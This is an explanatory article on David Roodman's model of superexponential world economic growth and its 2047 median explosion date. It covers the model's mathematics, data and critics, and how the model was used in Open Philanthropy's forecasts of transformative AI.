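# David Roodman's model of explosive economic growth and his re-examination of published research

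## David Roodman, Open Philanthropy and the question of accelerating growth

David Roodman is a researcher known for reconstructing published social science studies from their data to check whether the findings hold, and for a mathematical model of world economic growth since 10,000 BCE. When he fits the model to that history and projects it forward, world output becomes infinite at a finite date, with 2047 as the median year. He built the model as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

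Roodman described his indirect path into economics in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?* (2018). He finished a degree in theoretical mathematics at Harvard in 1990 and went to Cambridge for another year of it, but he stopped going to lectures, read books on economics and ecology instead, and failed his exams. He stayed away from economics as a profession because he thought economists were too sure of models that conflicted with reality. After a year at a small non-profit in Philadelphia, he spent nine years on environmental policy at the Worldwatch Institute in Washington, then eleven on development policy at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in the same city. He then worked briefly at the Gates Foundation. In 2015 he became an adviser to GiveWell, which evaluates charities,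 and then to Open Philanthropy. He has no doctorate and has never taken a class in economics or statistics. He learned the methods on the job by reproducing an influential study of foreign aid with the help of a textbook.

That interview, published on 28 August 2018, concerns his reviews of other people's research on subjects such as prisons and deworming. Open Philanthropy published his long blog post on the growth model, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, on 15 June 2020, along with a draft of the technical paper. He posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, with a new abstract but still with the 2020 date on its cover.

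The abstract of Roodman's 2020 draft, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, opened with large questions about the human past and future, such as how likely shocks are, from mild recessions to pandemics, and whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs. In the abstract of the 2026 version, which has the same title, Roodman presents the exercise as a test of the ordinary forecast that growth will settle down. The median year is 2047 in both the post and the new abstract.

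Open Philanthropy had practical reasons to ask about growth over such a span. In 2020 its priorities included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, health-related science and the safety of artificial intelligence. To choose among such different causes, its staff had to take a view on how much people in the far future matter, what could end civilisation and whether AI could surpass human intelligence. The shape of past growth bears on the last two questions. If the world economy keeps growing at 2 or 3% a year, this century looks much like the last one. If growth tends to speed up, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution could arrive within the lifetime of people alive today, and Roodman thought AI was its most plausible cause. Because the range of possible paths was so wide, he concluded that funders should try to make the bad ones less likely and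 the good ones more likely.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Roodman measures the size of the human economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In 2019 it was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. For example, the number of people carrying a virus grows exponentially if it doubles every week, no matter how many carriers there already are. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares the two. Its right-hand column follows a made-up population series from Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay on the history of the idea. The middle column starts with the same first doubling and keeps the rate fixed.

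| Population | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 1,000 years (by AD 1000) | 1,000 years (by AD 1000) |
| 200 to 400 million | 1,000 years (by AD 2000) | 500 years (by AD 1500) |
| 400 to 800 million | 1,000 years (by AD 3000) | 250 years (by AD 1750) |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 1,000 years (by AD 4000) | 125 years (by AD 1875) |

The numbers in the right-hand column (1,000, 500, 250, 125 and so on) never add up to more than 2,000, however many are included. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before the year 2000, when the population becomes infinite. Roodman calls this an explosion. Exponential growth, however fast, never produces one, because the quantity is still finite at every date.

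The human record looks more like the right-hand column than the middle one. Roodman estimates that the earliest doublings of world output probably took millennia, while the latest took 19 years. Few economists expect this pattern to continue, and Roodman (2020) explains why in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Poorer countries have grown faster, largely by catching up with richer ones, but that faster growth ends once they have caught up, as it did in Japan. These facts suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, output would double about every 28 years.

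This is an inside view, a forecast that starts from the details of the case. An outside view starts instead from how often similar things have happened before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they add the outside view to the inside one. Roodman's model is an outside view of the world economy. He asks how growth rates have changed over twelve thousand years and what that record implies for the next change. He claims only that forecasters may learn something from the conflict between the two views, not that the outside view should override the inside one.

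### The doomsday equation of 1960

Roodman's model is based on an equation from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper about population published in *Science* in November 1960. The paper predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

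Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite. They can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play that game better. So where the standard equation has a population *N* growing at a fixed rate *a*, they let the rate rise with the population:

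*a* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*)

Solving this gives the size of the population at any time *t*:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *t*₀ is doomsday, the date at which the denominator reaches zero. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with *K* at 179 billion and *k* at 0.990. Since *k* is close to 1, the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left, so the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

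The curve fit the past well. The estimates differed from it by about 7% on average, across two millennia that included several technological revolutions. Extended backwards, though, the curve implies that the first human lived some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues reported this themselves, and noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

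The exact day was a joke; it was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues chose the date first, somewhat informally, and then fitted the curve to it. The stated margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032, so the passing of that one day would do little to test the prediction.

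The population figures are much more conclusive. For mid-2025 the formula gives about 131 billion people, growing at 72% a year. The actual figures for 2025 were 8.22 billion and 0.9%, according to World Bank data on Meanwhile's *Globe*, a statistics site. By October 2026 the total was around 8.3 billion, as DeGeurin reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast stayed close to the actual population until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the paper, and then fell by half. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

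Cohen says von Foerster went wrong by not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, interprets this proposal as the paper's real point and the infinite population as a tongue-in-cheek way of reaching it. No such mechanism was ever set up for the world, but the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

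Roodman sees the episode as a reason for humility, since a grand projection went wrong almost as soon as it was published, but he does not think it refutes the idea of accelerating growth. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people, who lived about as poorly as before. In the last century or so, families have instead become smaller and richer. Population is therefore no longer a good measure of the human enterprise, but total output, whose growth has slowed much less, may still be one. Roodman modeled GWP because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

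### Kremer and the link between people and ideas

Von Foerster had offered only a loose reason why a larger population should grow faster, and economists supplied a more rigorous one. Simon Kuznets pointed out, also in 1960, that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Unlike a plough or a field, an idea can be used by one person without leaving less for anyone else. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology each speed the other's growth. Growth in Lee's equations can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any finite date.

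In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer adapted Lee's model and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. No comparable series for output existed, so Kremer usually assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that income per person stayed fixed, because whenever better technology produced more food, the population grew until people were as poor as before. Under that assumption, the level of technology can be inferred from the size of the population, so one equation can describe both. It is the same as von Foerster's equation, and it also implies that the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

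Kremer's test was also more demanding than fitting a curve to population over time. For each interval between two population estimates, he tested whether the population at the start could account for the growth rate that followed. Roodman writes this relationship with an exponent, *B*, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with population. Growth is exponential when *B* is 0, and when *B* is 1 the growth rate is proportional to population, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate. Roodman reports Kremer's estimate of *B* as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the population multiplied the growth rate by about 2.3, but the estimate is only about two standard errors from 1. Von Foerster's curve has an exponent of 1.01 in the same terms.

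That estimate uses data only up to 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide, so it leaves out the decades in which more output no longer meant more people. Roodman's own objection was statistical: Kremer treated chance as a separate error added to each interval, whereas in an accelerating system a shock carries forward. An epidemic that delays an invention, for example, also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman wanted an equation that included chance at every moment, so that he could estimate when growth might take off and how uncertain that date was.

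## How the growth model works and what it predicts

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman's preferred data series has 36 values for GWP, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Each is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. The table shows a selection, with average growth rates calculated from his figures.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
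|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.2% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.3% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.7% |

The early figures are educated guesses. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for a bare subsistence income. Most people lived only slightly above that level until about 1800, so the early part of the series mainly tracks population. Roodman takes population up to 1400 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who conceded, half-jokingly, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Historians infer early populations from ancient censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming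 could feed. Their published totals seldom differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

Income estimates before 1500 are even rougher. Maddison has world figures for only two earlier years, 1 and 1000, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death, since historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. To allow for such errors, he gives the oldest values about a third of the weight of modern ones. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier numbers are even more conjectural, and because human society may have worked differently before language. From 1950 on, he keeps one value per decade plus 2019, since yearly figures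 mix short booms and slumps into the long trend.

Despite these weaknesses, the acceleration is too large to be explained by bad guesses. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) noted that growth in Roodman's data first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise therefore took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred.

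### From the equation to a date

Roodman applies to output the equation that von Foerster and Kremer had applied to population. If *Y* is GWP, then

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

The constant *s* sets the general pace, and *B* is the exponent that Kremer estimated for population. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* for output is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by 47%, and the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large.

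The growth rate is the yearly change in output divided by output, so the equation can also take the form d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*). Dividing both sides by *Y*^(1+*B*) and integrating over time gives

*Y*^(−*B*) = *s* × *B* × (*T* − *t*)

The left side, *Y*^(−*B*), shrinks as output grows. The right side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at the date *T*. *Y*^(−*B*) can only be zero if *Y* is infinite, so output grows without limit as *T* approaches. This happens for any *B* above zero, however small.

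Substituting the solution back into the first equation gives a simple rule:

growth rate = 1 / (*B* × (*T* − *t*))

The growth rate depends only on *B* and the number of years left until *T*, and it doubles each time that number halves. With *B* at 0.552 and *T* at 2047, growth should be about 6.7% in 2020, 8.6% in 2026 and 30% in about 2041. These figures leave out chance. In the full model, which includes it, the probability that growth has reached 30% passes 50% in 2043.

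Even the 2020 figure is nearly twice the average growth rate between 2000 and 2019. The curve can fit the past well and still miss recent growth by this much because the equation links growth to the size of the economy, not to how fast it grew the year before.

On a graph with suitably stretched axes, the solution is a straight line, and Roodman's data lie close to it throughout. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the output of 2007, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

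However, the predicted date of the explosion depends heavily on where the data stop. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a similar curve, equivalent to a *B* of 0.5, to world output from the year 1 to 1973. That curve reaches infinite output on 23 July 2005.

### Adding chance

To include shocks such as plagues, wars and inventions, Roodman used stochastic calculus, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century to describe quantities that receive a random nudge at every instant. Economists have used it since the 1970s to price stock options. The full equation in Roodman's paper is

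d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) + *δ* × *Y*) d*t* + *σ* × √(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

The left side is the change in output over an instant. The first term in the brackets is the accelerating growth already described, and *δ* adds a constant rate of depreciation or appreciation. d*W* is a random shock, equally likely to be up or down, and *σ* sets its strength. The square root makes the shocks larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how much chance has affected economic history.

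Roodman again uses *Y*^(−*B*), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With chance included, this quantity stops falling steadily and follows a kind of random walk that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951. Feller's work gives the probability of each possible later value, given the present one. Roodman can therefore calculate how likely the whole recorded series is for any choice of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ*, and pick the four values that make it most likely, a method called maximum likelihood.

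Roodman checked the method on artificial histories in which he had set *B*. His estimates of *B* had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 using Kremer's method. The method therefore estimates *B* well if the equation is right, but this check does not test the equation itself.

The fitted depreciation rate is about 0.003% a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Roodman considers a rate this low implausible for machines or skills, which wear out or fade, but reasonable if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

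### What the fitted model predicts

Each run of the model produces an alternative history. Roodman started twenty runs in 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not done so by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. Actual gross world product (GWP) stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs.

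From that starting point, the median year of explosion is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. An eventual explosion is almost certain. The chance that one never happens is about 1 in 6 billion in the paper and 1 in 100 million in the blog post.

Starting from actual output in 2019, the model's chance of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range reflects uncertainty about the median, assuming the equation is correct.

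The choice of data matters too, as the four versions in Roodman's paper show.

| Data used | *B* | Median explosion, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.429 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.630 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 |

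Errors in the ancient figures have less effect. Roodman lowered the whole series and then raised it, changing the oldest values by a factor of about 2.7 and recent ones by almost nothing. The median year of the projected explosion moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. Recent figures matter much more. When he ended the preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031, so nineteen more years of ordinary growth delayed the projected explosion by sixteen years.

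The version of the paper he posted in May 2026 does not extend this test. Its data still end in 2019, and none of its sources is later than 2020, so the 2047 date does not reflect the pandemic or anything since.

He also tried the equation on population and income per person. For population, the median predicted date of the explosion is 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen. The equation fits income per person poorly, and half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE explode by 6600 BCE.

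When fitted to the million-year series with yearly modern data, the model gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman offers two explanations. One is that humanity was very lucky, since only a species that took off could look back and fit such a model. The other is that the model is substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

### Testing the model on earlier history

A curve fitted to all the data will seem to fit them well, so Roodman used a harder test. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated many paths up to that date. If the equation were right, the actual values would be spread evenly over the simulated range, with no pattern from one date to the next.

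The model's errors go in the same direction for several observations in a row. Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths the model predicted from 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fit included the early decades of industrial growth. All four values from 1990 onwards were low in the predicted range.

Roodman also ran formal tests on the preferred fit, using the full series. The values passed the test for even spread, possibly because there were too few to reveal a failure, but they failed the test for independence. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. The equation is missing some influence that lasts for decades, so the odds of 1 in 10^69 are hard to take literally, because they account only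 for the randomness in the equation.

### Why economic theory allows an explosion

Roodman argues that his equation is a special case of standard growth theory, if that theory lets technology depend on the economy. This matters because fitting a curve to past data would, by itself, be a weak reason to expect growth to accelerate.

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow built the growth model that students still learn. In a typical version, the economy produces output from labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology (know-how). People consume part of the output and reinvest the rest in capital and human capital. Davidson explains that reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth, because each new machine adds less when the workforce and technology stay the same. Long-run growth has to come from labour and technology, which the model assumes grow at fixed rates.

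Solow's model produces steady growth only because he assumed it. Roodman sees some humility in leaving the source of technology for later research. But the model implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology advances, even though richer societies spend more on research. Paul Romer and other economists later made technology endogenous, meaning that it advances because people invest part of output in it.

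Roodman illustrates this effect with a simple example. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Nothing wears out, and each unit of output adds one unit to every factor.

- After one generation, each factor has grown from 1 to 2. Twice as many workers, machines and skills would double output by themselves, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output is 4.
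- In the next generation there is four times as much to invest. Each factor grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output is 6 × 6, or 36.

Output first quadruples and then grows ninefold. One more round would take each factor to 42 and output to 1,764, a 49-fold rise. If technology stayed at 1, output would double each round (1, 2, 4, 8), which is ordinary exponential growth.

The paper presents a more realistic version of the model, which includes depreciation and makes each advance in technology harder than the last. Roodman simulated it twice from a Stone Age start with many people and little else. In one run, the initial stocks of technology, capital and human capital were 0.3% larger than in the other. The economy with the larger stocks barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the other never escaped decline. When growth explodes in this model, it does so in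 every factor at once, and each factor increasingly follows the single-variable equation. Roodman uses this result to justify modeling GWP alone.

In Roodman's model, growth can speed up even as new ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can spend much more on research. The growing difficulty would have to be very strong to keep growth under control. The model represents it with an exponent that links the existing level of technology to the productivity of further research, and the exponent is negative when past progress makes new progress harder. With Roodman's other settings, the economy remains unstable as long as this exponent is above −9. He puts it at about −3 for the United States since 1930, by adapting work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

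On this view, steady growth is what needs explaining. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that it ultimately comes from population growth. Roodman finds this sensible but notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant. Without a better theory, he thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is temporary. This leaves open whether growth would next speed up or slow down.

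### What the infinity means

Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the model no longer applies in extreme conditions, much as the equations of classical physics fail near the speed of light. He also discusses several things the model leaves out.

The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches the whole world instantly, but real inventions take time to spread. Any delay keeps output finite, though output could still become enormous, most plausibly through AI. Roodman adds that if AI systems keep the economic accounts a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds as part of gross world product.

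The model also leaves out nature, although the economy depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, which arrives at a limited rate. Roodman therefore added a stock of natural resources to the multi-factor model. Left alone, the stock grows by 0.1% a year, but economic activity depletes it. At first the growing stock helps, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier than without it. Then the booming economy uses up resources faster than they renew, and output collapses to zero. Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because the model holds people's behaviour fixed, when in fact they would change it as resources ran down. Still, the scenario shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinity in the simpler version is not a good reason to reject all such models.

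Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign of instability. When an economy's growth depends on its size, a small push in either direction tends to amplify itself, so GWP might one day shoot up, crash, or do some of both.

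## Criticisms of the model, its use in AI forecasts and its record since 2020

Critics of Roodman's model agree that the world economy grows far faster now than it did in 10,000 BCE. They question whether growth sped up gradually, as his equation assumes, and whether the cause of the speed-up still operates.

### Gradual acceleration or separate surges

Kremer had claimed that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed the evidence for this claim and found very little support. He wrote nearly all of the paper before Roodman's post appeared, so he mainly criticized Kremer, but Roodman's series depends on similarly rough early figures.

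As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Newer archaeological studies, which use radiocarbon dates to track population, often show a burst of growth in one region during one millennium. Garfinkel also ran a regression like Kremer's on population up to 1700. His confidence interval for the growth exponent *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for exponential growth. On this reading, economic growth may not have been accelerating before the industrial revolution, which could then have been a one-off.

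Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. His own estimate for output, about 0.55, is well below 1 and still leads to an explosion. This is a good answer to the attack on Kremer's strict proportionality but a weaker one to the regression, because an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 means the early population data are consistent with both exponential growth and growth that eventually explodes.

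Roodman also objected that the rival accounts had no testable model of error. Without one, a researcher can draw any curve through a population graph and call the gaps noise. A proper test has to specify how the errors should behave, for instance that each is independent of the last. If someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 and the population keeps climbing, all the later errors are positive, which shows that the curve is wrong. Kremer's was the only earlier paper Roodman had found that checked its errors this way. Still, he admitted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

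In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth accelerated gradually. Population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. He calculated that at the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold (5^(10,000/1,700)) over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimate for the year 1 is 168 million people, which would imply only about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, far below the usual estimate of 4 million. Growth must therefore have been slower before the year 0 than after it.

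However, Christiano accepted that this depends on the population figure for the year 0. If that figure is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a roughly 100-fold rise, which is quite believable. Much of the evidence for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions depends on this doubtful figure.

Christiano still preferred gradual acceleration because growth clearly rose over the centuries after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. He also thought that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, for example, and farming societies had little organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something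 caused them all to change together.

The economist Robin Hanson had developed the idea of surges in 2000, describing history as a succession of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a steady growth rate much higher than the one before. His model has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's, so it should fit the data better, but Christiano thought it fit the period after 1500 badly.

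Hanson's view that growth comes in surges does not support a forecast of steady growth either, unless there is a reason to think the surges have stopped. Extrapolating from the few transitions on record, he thought a new growth mode could well arrive within a century, with output doubling every few days or weeks. Roodman pointed out that, by the same logic, another mode could follow within days and double output in seconds, which is practically an explosion.

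Roodman granted that growth may be episodic, since output as high as it was in 1820 had been unlikely under his own model. He also thought there was a significant chance that the episodes were over. But he thought a forecaster who gives the accelerating model even a little credence should take extreme outcomes much more seriously.

### The missing link between output and population

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson accepted that population and ideas had long driven each other's growth but argued that this feedback had stopped. Kremer had found some evidence of the earlier feedback in five regions that developed in isolation from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE.

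Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when more output stopped leading to more people in developed countries. This explanation would predict the steady growth in income per person that the leading economies have had since about 1900.

Roodman's single equation contains no population term, but the theory he uses to justify it lets output increase the population. Even with a fixed population, growth can explode in that theory. Davidson objects that this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with a century of steady growth.

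Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas become harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. These models are consistent with the steady income growth that Roodman noted in the United States despite slowing population growth, because the number of researchers kept growing exponentially. They also imply that income growth will eventually slow if population growth continues to slow.

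Davidson also objected that Roodman's model does not account for the current growth rate. The model put growth in 2020 at about 7%, when the leading economies were growing at about 2%. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%, which is in the range Open Philanthropy associates with transformative AI. The model therefore starts about halfway to that rate, measured in doublings, and skips the slower half, because each doubling of the growth rate in the model takes half as long as the last.

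When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5% growth in 2020, close to the recent world average, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. A starting rate of 2% moved it to about 2110.

He also built an alternative, the growth multiplier model. It splits history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold and divides each period's growth rate by the previous period's to get a multiplier. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To project future growth, the model starts with today's rate and repeatedly multiplies it by randomly chosen past multipliers, with recent ones more likely to be chosen.

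This model gives a median date of 2093 for 30% growth, a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson considers Roodman's dates too early. He considers the new model's dates somewhat too late, because in that model one slow period holds back all later growth. The long record points to acceleration in both models, but the date can move by half a century depending on how much weight a model gives recent growth.

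### Acceleration without infinity

More recent work questions whether accelerating growth has to reach infinity at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any quantity whose growth depends on its own size. If output *Y* grows at a speed *f*(*Y*), the time it takes to rise from *Y*₀ to infinity is

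*t* = ∫ d*Y* / *f*(*Y*), from *Y*₀ to infinity

If output *Y* increases by *f*(*Y*) per year, it becomes infinite at a finite date when the integral of 1/*f*(*Y*) from current output to infinity is finite. In Roodman's equation, *f*(*Y*) is *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*), and the integral is finite whenever *B* is above zero. If *f*(*Y*) is instead *Y* × log *Y*, the integral is infinite, so output stays finite at every date even though its growth rate rises without limit. The explosion in Roodman's model therefore depends on the form of his equation, and a record of accelerating growth is not enough to show that output will explode.

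Few smooth equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that such growth becomes the normal case once improvements come in separate rounds that each take some time. Suppose computers speed up their own development, so that their speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so speed can't become infinite, however large the gain from each round.

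Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found that any fixed delay in the feedback prevents an explosion in the models they studied. In a version with randomness and no delay, uncertainty about the explosion's date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so the date does not become relatively easier to predict as it approaches.

Roodman never expected infinite output and had already noted that delays would prevent it, so this objection mainly affects how to interpret the year 2047. Growth of 30% a year is a more meaningful threshold, because an economy can reach it without being on a path to infinite output.

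### Use in forecasts of transformative AI

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI (AI that raises world growth to about 20 to 30% a year) might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, estimated when the computing power needed for it would become affordable. In a draft report, she put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those probabilities are high for such an extraordinary event, and Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy examined whether economics gave good reason to reject them. If growth were sure to stay near 3% until 2100, transformative AI could not, by definition, arrive this century.

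Roodman's long view was useful because it shows that growth has risen above its previous range before. In 1750, someone could have ruled out 3% growth because growth had never exceeded 0.3%. Most economists remain unconvinced by such arguments. In a 2018 survey, experts expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and none of their answers implied even a 10% chance of explosive growth. However, the experts saw only twentieth-century data and were not asked directly about explosive growth.

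Davidson's own tentative probabilities for growth in world income per person up to 2100 were:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5 to 5% | about 25% |
| Average below 1.5% | about 40% |

He rounded the figures, so they add up to slightly more than 100%. On another day, he wrote, he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15% or 60%. He was confident only that it should be above 10%.

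To reach his estimate, Davidson started with a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a skilled person can do remotely. He gave an 80% chance that AI able to replace human workers tends to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying these gives 27%. None of the three numbers comes from extending Roodman's curve, although the history of accelerating growth contributes to the 80%.

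Davidson advised against using the curve to predict the timing of AI. He thought AI could restore the old feedback, because higher output could pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas. But Roodman's model assumes that the feedback is already operating, so it cannot forecast when AI will restart the feedback.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked out the date for transformative AI implied by Roodman's model. He measured Roodman's graph with a ruler and found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040. Cotra defines AI as transformative if the world economy more than doubles within four years of the AI's development, so Kokotajlo put its arrival at about 2037. From the spread of paths, he estimated a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

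Kokotajlo began this exercise by warning readers against using the model to predict AI, because forecasts such as Cotra's use more relevant information. He noted that the projected date of the explosion had kept moving later for decades, as it had for fusion power. He said anyone who still wanted to use the model should move the median date well past 2037 and widen the range. He thought the model's proper use was to answer people who dismiss transformative AI as unprecedented.

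Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had prompted Davidson's investigation, brought these ideas to a wider audience in 2021 in a series of essays called "The Most Important Century". One essay describes a hypothetical machine that makes instant copies of people, which would restore the link between output and the number of minds at work. Another, "This Can't Go On", argues that today's growth is itself abnormal. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 10^70 times larger in 8,200 years, more than the likely number of atoms in the galaxy. This calculation shows that steady growth must end at some point, but not whether growth will speed up first.

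### Growth since 2020

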